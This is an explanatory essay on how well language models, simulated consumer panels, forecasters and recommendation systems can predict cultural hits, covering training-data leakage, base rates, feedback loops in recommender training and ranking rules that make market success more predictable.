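Testing whether a language model can predict a past hit works only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the outcome can leak into such a test. A model that can search the web may find reports written afterwards, and a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. They prevent both by choosing a past date before the outcome existed in the model's training data and letting the model read only posts written before that date.

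Leakage can make a large difference to measured accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that commercial models' accuracy fell by up to 19.1 percentage points on items released after the models' training data ended. The researchers' own small models fell by less than 5 points overall, even though their accuracy on songs collapsed.

Language models memorise some books much more than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimates that Llama 3 70B had memorised 37% of *A Game of Thrones* but only 0.4% of *After I'm Gone*, a much less famous novel. If someone asked this model which of the two would sell better, a correct answer would be no evidence of foresight. Famous works aren't always memorised more, though. The figure for the bestseller *A Little Life* was also below 0.5%, and *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.15,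 between how well a model had memorised a scientific paper and how often others later cited it. But a model may have learned that a book was a bestseller without memorising any of its sentences.

Asking the model to forget doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore what they knew were a poor substitute for models that really didn't know the outcome. Researchers therefore have to use recent products or old models. Li and Jacobson chose GPT-4o because its training data ended before their test papers appeared, so we can't tell from their result how well today's best models would do. They also report a rank correlation of 0.62 for the five-year citations of papers from 2021. That figure is less reliable, because the language model that converted the abstracts into numbers came out years after those papers and may have learned from text about the ones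 that became famous.

### Samples with too many hits

Hits are rare, but many researchers test on samples where they are common. *Empirical Evidence on Genre-Time Correlation in Box-Office Success* (2026) uses the 200 biggest box-office hits of all time and 100 of the biggest disasters. Dogan and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared only the most popular 5% of memes with the least popular 5% and reported about 80% accuracy. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) tests its system only on hashtags that had trended on the Chinese social network Weibo, so hashtags that nobody picked up are missing.

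Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of hits and 90% of flops. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 90% of the products it flags really are hits. A label then uses it on 100,000 new songs, of which 1% will be hits:

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 hits.
- It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 flops.
- Of the 10,800 songs it flags, 900 are hits, or 8.3%.

If h is the share of hits among all releases, the share of flagged products that are hits is

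0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h))

| Hits among all products | Hits among flagged products |
|---|---|
| 67% (as in the film sample) | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

If 1% of releases are hits, the classifier would have to catch 90% of hits and correctly reject 99.1% of flops for half of the songs it flags to be hits. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can find hits, since a program that called every song a flop would be right 99% of the time. The real share of flagged songs that are hits would probably be below 8%, because a sample of extreme successes and failures leaves out middling products, which are the hardest to distinguish from hits.

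An 8% success rate can still be valuable. A label that signed 100 artists at random from the flagged songs could expect about eight hits instead of one. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about biotechnology papers. Language models were better than random selection at finding the papers that patents later cited most, especially when choosing only the top 1%, but they were poor at estimating the impact of a single paper.

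### Fame as an input

Many forecasts do well because they factor in how famous the maker is. In the Comcast study by Agah and colleagues, the best Llama model picked the top film 17% less often than BERT when given the genre, synopsis, mood and content rating. When also given the cast, the crew and the cast's awards, it picked the top film 28% more often than BERT. *LLM4Impact* (2026) likewise predicts a paper's citations from its authors, institution and journal or conference as well as its text.

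A streaming service has good reason to use fame to predict sales. But fame partly reflects earlier luck, as follower counts did on Twitter, so accurate predictions based on it don't show that a model can recognise a good script. Li and Jacobson's system leaves out authors and institutions, so its results are better evidence that a paper's content helps predict its success.

### Asking simulated consumers

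Before launching a product, companies often describe it to a few hundred people and ask how likely they are to buy it. A language model can imitate such a panel cheaply. A researcher tells it to answer as a person of a certain age, income and region, and repeats this for each panel member. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of 9,300 Americans who had rated 57 ideas for personal care products. The team came from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive.

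When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models usually gave a 3, while most people had given a 4 or a 5. The researchers therefore let the models answer in words and measured how closely each answer resembled five reference statements, one for each rating. The spread of ratings was then much closer to the human one, and the simulated panel reached 90% of "human test–retest reliability" in its comparison of the products.

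The 90% is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of predictions the panel got right. Maier and colleagues randomly split the people who had rated each product into two halves and measured how well the two halves' average ratings correlated. They then divided the simulated panel's correlation with one of the halves by that figure. If the two human halves had a correlation of 0.70, for example, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of 0.63 for the simulated panel. This standard is easier than it seems, because both halves contain sampling noise. A perfect forecast would contain none, so its correlation with either half would be about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70), and 0.63 is only 75% of that.

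The simulated panel scored 88%, compared with 65% for a conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest. But the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well on others. The surveys also measured only what people said they would buy, and nobody checked those answers against sales.

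Simulated people did worse in a test on social attitudes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four language models against large surveys from the United States and 63 countries. None predicted individual answers better than the best statistical model that used only people's demographic details, and larger language models didn't solve the problem. The language models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. A company that used a simulated panel to choose which group to target would often choose the wrong one. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) advises checking simulated panels against real people's responses, and abandoning a panel if the errors are too severe.

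Asking a model which product it likes is even less reliable. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models chose between critically acclaimed films that had sold few tickets and commercial successes that critics had ignored. All eight favoured the acclaimed films, and GPT-5.4 chose them in 88% of the pairs.

Even a perfect panel of this kind would only estimate quality, as the independent world did in Music Lab, because each simulated person answers without seeing what the others chose. It couldn't predict which of several good songs will get an early lead, or how far that lead will grow. This limit probably matters less for deodorant, which people rarely choose because their friends did, than for novels. Researchers can instead let simulated people see one another's choices, but different runs may then produce different winners.

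### What forecasting tournaments show

AI has improved rapidly at forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

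In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells its forecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It said that language models had not matched those forecasters in work for clients, though it called this a small sample. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that AI is now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that it could not compete with them.

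Success in these tournaments may not carry over to picking hits. Many questions about world events are about things already under way, so a forecaster can gather news, look up how often similar events have happened and update the estimate as the date approaches. Predicting next week's number one from this week's chart would be the equivalent in a cultural market. A first novel has no chart history, and research can't reveal early chance events that haven't happened yet. Predicting exact sales also differs from judging whether an event will happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no good evidence that language models extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised models do.

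The tournaments also compare AI with people, who are often poor at picking hits. So an AI system could match the best editor in publishing and still miss most bestsellers.

A convincing test would start with a complete list of forthcoming releases, such as every first novel that the large publishers will bring out in one season. Before anyone could order the books, researchers would collect sales forecasts for each one from the AI system, the publishers' editors, and a simple formula based on the advance and the marketing budget. They would keep the forecasts secret so that no publisher could promote a book because of them. A year later, they would score the forecasts for every book on the list, including the flops. If the AI system beat both the editors and the formula over several seasons, and found more of the top 1% with no more false alarms, its skill would have carried over to hits.

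## How accurate can a recommendation system be?

A streaming service can't keep its forecasts secret in this way, because it acts on them whenever it recommends something. Its recommendation system estimates what each user would like and shows those titles first. Recommendations lead to about 80% of viewing at Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). The forecasts therefore help produce the choices that the company later uses to judge them.

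### Taste, popularity and alternative rankings

People who call a recommendation system accurate may mean that it is good at predicting any of three things:

- taste: whether a particular person will like an item if it appears on their screen
- popularity: which items will do best across the whole market
- popularity under another ranking: which items would have done best if the platform had displayed them differently

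A simple formula shows how they are related:

expected plays of an item = sum over all users of (chance of seeing it) × (chance of playing it after seeing it)

Predicting taste requires only the probability that someone will choose an item once they see it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that, for each of two songs, 30% of the listeners who see it will play it. If 10,000 people see one song and 1,000 see the other, the songs will get about 3,000 and 300 plays. To predict that tenfold difference, the system would also need the number of people who will see each song.

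A platform controls much of this exposure, so it can probably predict popularity better than a record label can. It can also make its own forecast come true by putting a song on everyone's home page. But people also hear about songs from friends, charts and newspapers, and which songs they hear about depends on what others happened to choose earlier. It is harder still to predict how popular a song would be under a different ranking. A new ranking changes who sees what, and through social influence it can also change how people respond. Nobody can observe the result without running the market again, as the Music Lab researchers did.

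Predictions of a user's taste can also be tested far more often than predictions of a song's success, because one user may make hundreds of choices a year and each song succeeds or fails only once.

### How a system learns from its own recommendations

Most large platforms update their systems in a loop:

1. The system ranks the items for each user.
2. Users choose, mostly among the items near the top.
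3. The platform records their choices in a log.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the log, and the new model produces the next ranking.

A recommendation system's log records what people chose, but not what they would have chosen from a different list. If a user didn't click on a song, they may have disliked it or never seen it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early account of this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A user's taste affects both what the system recommends and what the user picks, so the log doesn't show how much the recommendation contributed to the choice.

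Testing a new model on logged choices can favor models that copy the old system. Developers commonly hide some of the logged choices from the new model and check whether it ranks those items near the top. If the old system always put song A first and never displayed song B, the log will contain many plays of A and none of B. A model that copies the old ranking will score well, while one that puts B first will get no credit for it, even if most users would have preferred B.

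Chaney and colleagues warn that testing new recommendation systems on data from an existing one favours systems similar to it. For example, many researchers test new systems on public data from the film site MovieLens, which uses collaborative filtering (recommending what similar people have chosen). Chaney and colleagues expect other collaborative filtering systems to have an advantage in these tests.

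### Weighting clicks by exposure

Imagine a site that recommends one of two items to each of its 1,000 visitors, with a nine in ten chance of recommending the worse one.

| | Better item | Worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who saw it | 100 | 900 |
| Share of them who clicked | 30% | 10% |
| Clicks | 30 | 90 |
| Chance of exposure | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight of each click | 10 | 1.11 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 100 |

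The worse item has three times as many clicks, so a model trained on the raw numbers would give it even more exposure. The usual correction weights each click by the inverse of its chance of exposure:

estimated clicks if everyone saw the item = sum over its clicks of 1 / (chance of exposure)

Only one visitor in ten saw the better item, so each click on it counts as ten. The weighted totals, 300 and 100, are the clicks we would expect if all 1,000 visitors had seen both items. In a preliminary test with simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could lead users to items they liked more and make their choices less alike.

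The correction can't help an item that the site never displays, because there are no clicks to weight. It is also unreliable for items shown very rarely. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors had seen the better item, they would have clicked it about three times on average, and each click would have counted as 100. But about one time in seven, they would have clicked at most once, and the better item would have looked no better than the worse one.

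Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, propose adding noise to the popularity scores that academic search engines use, so that researchers come across less-cited papers. They want to encourage more varied ideas, but the noise would also help recommendation systems by providing data about how readers respond to obscure papers.

The weights must also be right for each person. Suppose the better item is a jazz record, and the 100 visitors who saw it were the site's only jazz fans. Counting each of their 30 clicks ten times would predict 300 clicks if all 1,000 visitors saw the record, although the other 900 might never click.

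*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) studied two million American Netflix users. People were much more likely to watch a title that Netflix had recommended to them than an average user would be without a recommendation. About 51% of this difference arose because Netflix picked people who were likelier to watch the title anyway, and another 42% because it picked people on whom a recommendation had an unusually large effect. The remaining 7% was the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user, which was still enough to roughly triple the chance of watching.

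To separate taste from exposure, Zielnicki and colleagues accounted for the information that Netflix's system had about each user. They attribute the remaining differences in what users saw to random variation, which Netflix introduces so that the system can learn. They then checked their model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. An outsider with only a log of clicks couldn't repeat this analysis.

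Even with the right weights, the estimate describes how people responded under the old conditions. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports, from a field experiment on MovieLens, that a recommendation can make people aware of a film and also make them think it is good. Some clicks therefore reflect trust in the system rather than the item's appeal.

Social influence is a further problem. If visitors to the imaginary site could see the click counts, the better item would have looked unpopular, with 30 clicks against 90. Under a fairer ranking it might take the lead, and more than 30% of visitors might then click on it. Weighting can improve an estimate of taste, but it can't show what would have become popular under another ranking.

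### Simulating years of retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one, with help from one of several recommendation systems. They compared these systems with an ideal one that knew everyone's tastes.

Training a system only once made users' choices slightly too similar for a while. Retraining it at every step made their choices increasingly similar, well beyond what the ideal system produced, without making users like them more. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices became most like other people's.

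This result depends on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the user the system rated most similar. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired users by their true tastes instead. This change to one line of code out of hundreds reversed the conclusion for two of the systems, which now made users less alike than the ideal system did. Winecoff and colleagues consider both measures reasonable. The replication, which *T-RECS* (2021) also describes, averaged 400 runs of each system, compared with ten in the original, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

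Later simulations used real purchase histories and distinguished between individual and collective diversity. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how one can rise while the other falls. Four people each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. After they start using a recommendation system, all four consume A and B. Each person now consumes a greater variety, but the group as a whole consumes only two items instead of four.

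Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern for online shopping in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories and simulated two more years, retraining each recommendation system every month. Simulated shoppers followed recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves.

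The researchers compared shoppers who always followed recommendations with shoppers who never did. Those who followed them spread their individual purchases more evenly, with Gini coefficients 11% to 35% lower depending on the system. For most systems, though, the market as a whole became less diverse, by up to 28%.

Collective diversity fell most with LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between shoppers and products. It eventually recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled. But the most accurate system in the study, a neural network called NeuMF, left collective diversity almost unchanged and reduced the overlap by a third. Retraining a system on its own results therefore doesn't always concentrate demand.

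The same group's next paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight recommendation systems on Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient under one system, SpectralCF, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. In one sample of products, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36%, while every other product lost sales. The effects on Last.fm were much milder, which the researchers attribute to its larger and more fragmented catalogue.

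The 2026 paper revises the earlier conclusion about individual diversity. At the end of the two years, people who followed more recommendations usually still had more evenly spread consumption. But when the researchers tracked people over time at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell every month under every system, so they call the apparent increase "illusory".

That word may be too strong, and the decline in diversity isn't good evidence against recommendations either. Diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so simulated people narrowed their consumption even when they ignored the system. The design makes this likely, because when they chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were already popular or that they had consumed before.

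The measure of individual diversity is also misleading because it includes only products the person has bought. Someone who buys coffee and vitamins ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each has a coefficient of 0.41, which counts as less diverse even though they bought eleven different products instead of two.

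### Experiments on live platforms

Experiments with real users more often find that recommendations spread demand. The next table includes the Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues, the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, an experiment on an online store by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), and one at the furniture retailer Wayfair. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes the Wayfair experiment.

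| Platform | What the experiment compared | Effect across all users |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Personal podcast recommendations with podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | 6.0% more diverse |
| Wayfair | Personal recommendations with popular products | More diverse |
| Online store | Collaborative filtering with no recommendations | Less diverse |
| Netflix | An updated system with the system of up to two months earlier | 1.2% less concentrated |

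These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared recommendations with different alternatives. A list of popular products sends everyone to the same few items, so personal recommendations can easily spread demand more widely. Shoppers who get no recommendations find products in their own ways, so recommending what similar people bought can lead more of them to the same products. The Amazon simulations also compared recommendations with people choosing for themselves, and their results mostly agree with those of the online store experiment.

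Zielnicki and colleagues used their Netflix model to estimate how concentrated viewing would be under two alternative recommendation methods. One measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, the HHI of viewing would rise by 42.5%. It would rise by 37.5% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, the method it used about ten years earlier. That method infers a few numerical traits for each user and title from past choices. The Gini coefficient would change by about 1% or less in both cases. HHI depends mainly on the biggest hits, while the Gini coefficient also reflects differences among thousands of less popular titles.

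The Netflix experiment is the best evidence about a modern system. It included 8.6 million subscribers and ran for 60 days in 2025. Some subscribers received every improvement to the recommendations as Netflix introduced it, while others kept the old version. The improvements moved recommendations and plays away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to the next 45%. The HHI, a measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays. A 1.2% fall is equivalent to viewing being spread equally across about 101 titles instead of 100. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in the result, but the Spotify and Wayfair experiments found changes in the same direction.

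The Spotify experiment, with 852,937 users over two weeks in 2019, is weaker evidence about hits because it measured diversity across 13 podcast categories rather than individual podcasts. Listening could have become more diverse by this measure even if one podcast dominated each category. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. But among people who listened to any podcasts, each person's listening was 11.5% less diverse, the opposite of what happened in the four-item example. Spotify also didn't update the recommendations during the test, so the experiment can't show the effect of repeated retraining.

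None of these experiments created separate worlds. The two groups of Netflix subscribers read the same reviews and could talk to each other about what they were watching, so a title that became famous in one group would soon be famous in the other. The experiment shows how better recommendations changed people's viewing within one market, but not which titles would have become hits if everyone had used the older system for years. The simulations can model separate markets over years, but only with invented users.

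A platform could combine the two approaches by dividing its users into several large groups that have little contact, perhaps by country, and training a separate copy of the system on each group's log. With enough similar groups, researchers could compare the groups' hits after a year to see how much those hits depended on early choices.

### Accuracy and the best work

Before starting their later simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues tested the systems on real Amazon purchases. Each system recommended ten products to every shopper, and the researchers checked which of them the shopper went on to buy. Three of the eight systems show how little the score reveals about the range of products a system considers:

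| System | Recommended products bought, out of ten | Share of all products recommended |
|---|---|---|
| SGL | 1.5 | 71% |
| SpectralCF | 0.95 | 1.7% |
| ItemKNN | 0.77 | 61% |

SpectralCF was more accurate than ItemKNN, even though SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 products. A system can get a fair score this way because many people's next purchase is something popular. In the 2025 study, recommending the bestsellers to everyone scored 0.78 out of ten, compared with 1.4 for the best system. SGL was the most accurate system and recommended the widest range of products, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to avoid a narrow selection. But someone who saw only the accuracy scores would choose SpectralCF over ItemKNN without realising how few products it recommended.

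A good score shows that a system can predict what people choose among the things they come across, which is valuable to a streaming service suggesting something to watch tonight. The score is much weaker evidence that the system can find the best work, because an excellent film that hardly anyone has seen barely appears in the log. Even the improvements at Netflix made almost no difference to the less popular half of its catalogue. Aridor and colleagues think this is because too few people watch those titles for the system to learn who would like them.

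Aridor and colleagues couldn't determine whether the titles people newly chose with the improved recommendations suited them better or worse. Subscribers with these recommendations watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But they gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, and the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings didn't measurably change. They may just have tried extra titles that they would otherwise have skipped.

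A fairer test of a curator, whether a person or an AI system, would use new works that nobody has rated. The curator would rank the works, and the platform would then show each one to a random sample of users, without any sign of its popularity, and compare their responses with the ranking. A curator who did well would have shown skill at finding work that those users like. The curator could still be wrong about which works became hits after a general release with visible charts.

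## Can a platform make success more predictable?

Platforms decide whether to show charts and which items to put at the top. The Music Lab researchers chose to display download counts and, in experiment 2, to list the most downloaded songs first. A different display might have made the hits more predictable, even with the same songs and listeners.

Krumme and colleagues made this idea precise by dividing each download into two steps. A visitor first picks a song to try, then decides whether to download it. The first step depends on how attractive the title is, where the song is on the screen and how many downloads it already has. The second seems to depend only on the song, because the share of listeners who downloaded a given song after trying it was about the same in every world. People who tried songs with attractive titles were no more likely to download them than people who tried other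 songs.

Krumme and colleagues call this share the song's quality. The later term "conversion rate" is less confusing, because a song's popularity among people who choose independently also depends on its title.

If luck affects only the first step, a platform can reduce its effect, since it controls what people see first. Alex Pentland, one of the researchers, told MIT News that country stores did the same in 1904: "They put certain things up front so you'd see them." Position can't fully explain why the worlds diverged, though, because they also diverged in experiment 1, where the order was random.

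### The chance of trying a song

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, write the first step as a formula:

chance that the next listener tries song i = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the visibility of the song's position, Aᵢ is the appeal of its title, and Dᵢ is its number of downloads so far. The number α determines how many downloads an attractive title is worth. Krumme and colleagues, who devised the model, got the best fit with α = 900 for experiment 1 and α = 200 for experiment 2. Divided among the 48 songs, these values make an average title worth about 19 downloads in experiment 1 and 4 in experiment 2. By the end, an average song in an influence world had about 20 downloads in both experiments. By then, the counts therefore mattered about as much as the titles in experiment 1, but about five times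 as much in experiment 2.

The simulated worlds differed from one another about as much as the real ones, but the researchers had chosen α to achieve this. Extending the simulation of experiment 2 from 2,500 plays to 100,000 helped listeners find more songs they wanted but did not make success much more predictable. Downloads rose from 39 to 51 per hundred plays, while unpredictability (U) fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083. Sampling noise alone would have fallen to about a sixth of its original size.

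### Measure and optimize

Watts had advised companies to measure how people respond and react to that, instead of trying to predict it. Abeliuk and colleagues turned his advice into a policy they call "measure and optimize":

1. Let a few people try each song and record how many download it. The simulations used ten people per song.
2. For any order of the songs, multiply each song's chance of being tried by its conversion rate, and add up the results. This gives the expected downloads from the next visitor.
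3. Show the order with the highest total.
4. Record what visitors try and download, update the estimates, and return to step 2.

Fifty songs can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, too many to check one by one, but Abeliuk and colleagues found a fast way to calculate the best order. That order puts songs with above-average conversion rates at the top, starting with those that are both popular and good. Popular songs with poor conversion rates go at the very bottom, because they would draw the most listeners away from better songs.

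Here is one round with two songs, where the top position is three times as visible as the second:

| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the first sample of ten | 3 | 6 |
| Plays since then | 100 | 20 |
| Downloads since then | 30 | 12 |
| Estimated conversion rate | 33/110 = 0.3 | 18/30 = 0.6 |
| Value of the title, in downloads (αA) | 10 | 8 |
| Total attraction (αA + D) | 40 | 20 |

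A chart of downloads would put A on top. A's weight would then be 3 × 40 = 120 and B's 1 × 20 = 20, so the expected downloads from the next visitor would be (120 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.6) / 140 = 0.34. With B on top, the weights are 40 for A and 60 for B, and the expected downloads are (40 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.48, so the policy puts B on top. If the next visitor tries B and downloads it, B's count rises to 13 and its estimated conversion rate to 19/31, or 0.61.

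The order also determines which song wins. If A is on top, it gains three downloads for every one that B gains, so its lead grows. If B is on top, the ratio is reversed, and B overtakes A after about 30 more downloads. Under the formula, A can stay ahead forever in a chart ordered by downloads, because the top position triples a song's visibility while B's conversion rate is only twice A's. This differs from the MIT News report that better songs would gradually climb even a chart ordered by downloads.

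Abeliuk and colleagues compared ranking rules in 400 simulated runs of a market with 50 songs and 20,000 plays. Their policy produced more downloads than ranking by downloads, which produced more than random order. When the attractiveness of a song's title was unrelated to its conversion rate, the best song reliably won under their policy, with about ten times as many downloads as the others, and the results hardly varied between runs. Under ranking by downloads, the best song sometimes got very few. When the best songs had the least attractive titles, any of the four best could win under their policy, but the outcome was still more predictable than under ranking by downloads. Ranking by downloads was also the least predictable rule in *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016), where simulated visitors could go on to try another song.

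The researchers also proved that, under their policy, expected downloads per visitor never fall from one round to the next when counts are visible. When counts are hidden, expected downloads stay constant. The policy with visible counts therefore gets, on average, at least as many downloads as any ranking without them. The proof assumes that the platform knows every conversion rate. It concerns the number of downloads and doesn't guarantee that the same song gets the most downloads in every world.

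A second proof addresses which product wins. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) proves that the best product eventually takes the whole market under a simpler rule, which ranks products by conversion rate alone. The simpler rule can even sell more than measure and optimize, which maximizes expected purchases from the next visitor only. In the paper's example with three products, the best one has an unattractive title, so measure and optimize puts the second-best on top. Expected purchases from the first visitor are 0.463 under measure and optimize and 0.458 under the simpler rule, but over two visitors they are 0.946 and 0.975.

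### A test with real readers

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tried the simpler rule on 1,621 people. Each person chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. The experiment compared four displays, each tested in four worlds of about 100 people. Some displays included bars showing how many recommendations each story had received.

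| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest conversion rate first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest conversion rate first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the site listed the most recommended stories first, a different story won in each of the four worlds. When it ranked stories by conversion rate and showed the bars, two stories each won two worlds, and unpredictability was significantly lower (p < 0.01).

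This comparison makes the rule look better than it would on an ordinary platform. The researchers calculated conversion rates from all 16 worlds together, so the four worlds with this ranking always showed their stories in the same order, and worlds that share a list tend to produce the same winners. An ordinary platform has only one history to learn from, and chance events in that history would affect its early estimates. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

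### Can a platform measure quality?

Conversion rates are slow to measure. If half of all listeners would download a song, the typical error in an estimate from ten listeners is 16 percentage points. In the experiment with science stories, each story had about 160 readers by the end, which reduced the typical error to 4 points, but the stories' rates ranged only from about 35% to 50%. A platform needs about 800 plays of each song to tell a 50% rate from a 45% one with reasonable confidence.

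That may be feasible, since giving 800 plays to each of the roughly 106,000 tracks released every day would take 85 million plays, or about 0.6% of the world's daily streams on Luminate's figures. The bigger drawback is that listeners would have to sit through a lot of songs they didn't like.

The policy also depends on conversion rates staying the same when a song moves up the list or becomes popular. Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign that position or popularity bars changed how often readers recommended a story they had opened, but with so few readers per story, they could have missed a moderate effect. On MovieLens, a recommendation did seem to improve people's opinion of a film. If promotion also makes people like songs more, a platform that measures the conversion rates of songs it has already promoted will count some of its own influence as quality.

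Differences in taste are a more serious difficulty, because the model gives each song a single conversion rate. Suppose 70% of listeners would download only a pop song and the other 30% only a jazz song. Ranking by average conversion rate puts the pop song first for everyone. If the pop song eventually takes the whole market, 70 of every 100 listeners will download a song, whereas all 100 would if the platform showed each person the right one. Personal recommendations can solve this, but the platform then has to estimate a rate for each type of listener from fewer plays. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Gao and Bhadury, 2025) reports that Google users were more satisfied with new items when the system looked for the right audience for each one.

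### Hidden counts and random order

A platform that doesn't trust its estimates of quality could hide the counts. In the experiment with science stories, removing the popularity bars from the ranking by conversion rate reduced the top story's share from 35% to 27%. Removing them had no detectable effect on unpredictability, but the researchers calculated that detecting a difference of the size they saw would have required 50 worlds per display instead of four.

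Hiding the counts helps much less if the platform still sorts by them. In the two-song example, A would still gain almost two downloads for every one that B gains, because A would keep the top position. Abeliuk and colleagues cite experiments by Lerman and Hogg in which the order of a list, without any visible counts, created as much inequality and unpredictability as there was in Music Lab.

Random order removes this advantage and gives every item a chance to be tried. It produced the most equal results with real readers, but the fewest downloads in the simulations, because visitors had no help finding good songs. A platform could randomize only part of the screen to collect fairer data without making every visitor search the whole catalogue.

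### How ranking rules preserve early luck

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a social network to isolate the effect of ranking. In the simulation, 1,000 users wrote posts and responded to others for 30 days. Each feed contained 12 posts from the previous 36 hours, and users chose among them at random. Posts did not differ in quality and users did not copy one another's choices, so any lasting advantage came from the ranking rule or the network.

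| Ranking rule | Posts that anyone saw | Gini coefficient of posts' exposure | Peak correlation between early reactions and later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.5% | 0.68 | Not meaningful |
| Most popular first | 1.8% | 0.99 | Almost 1 |
| Liked by similar users | 99.4% | 0.20 | Below 0.03 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.1% | 0.57 | Below 0.15 |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 74.3% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
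| Several signals combined | 97.6% | 0.46 | Below 0.24 |

The rules for followed accounts reserved up to 60% of each feed for their posts. Newest-first ranking produces no meaningful correlation because posts drop out of the feed before early reactions can help them.

When the platform showed the most popular posts first, the correlation reached 0.98 within two hours. The ranking made success predictable only by preserving early differences that arose by chance. Because the reactions were random, a forecaster could predict a post's success from its early counts, as in the Pólya urn, but not from the post itself.

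When posts from followed accounts were ranked by popularity, the best-connected 5% of creators reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points higher than when the newest posts came first. This made success easier to predict from who had posted, although the best-connected creators' posts were no better than others'.

Larger feeds showed more posts and spread exposure more evenly. They weakened the link between early reactions and later exposure only when the platform ranked followed accounts by popularity. Under that rule, keeping posts in circulation for longer also made early leads last longer. As networks grew to 10,000 users, the rule behaved increasingly like popularity ranking across the whole platform, because people followed more accounts but their feeds stayed the same size.

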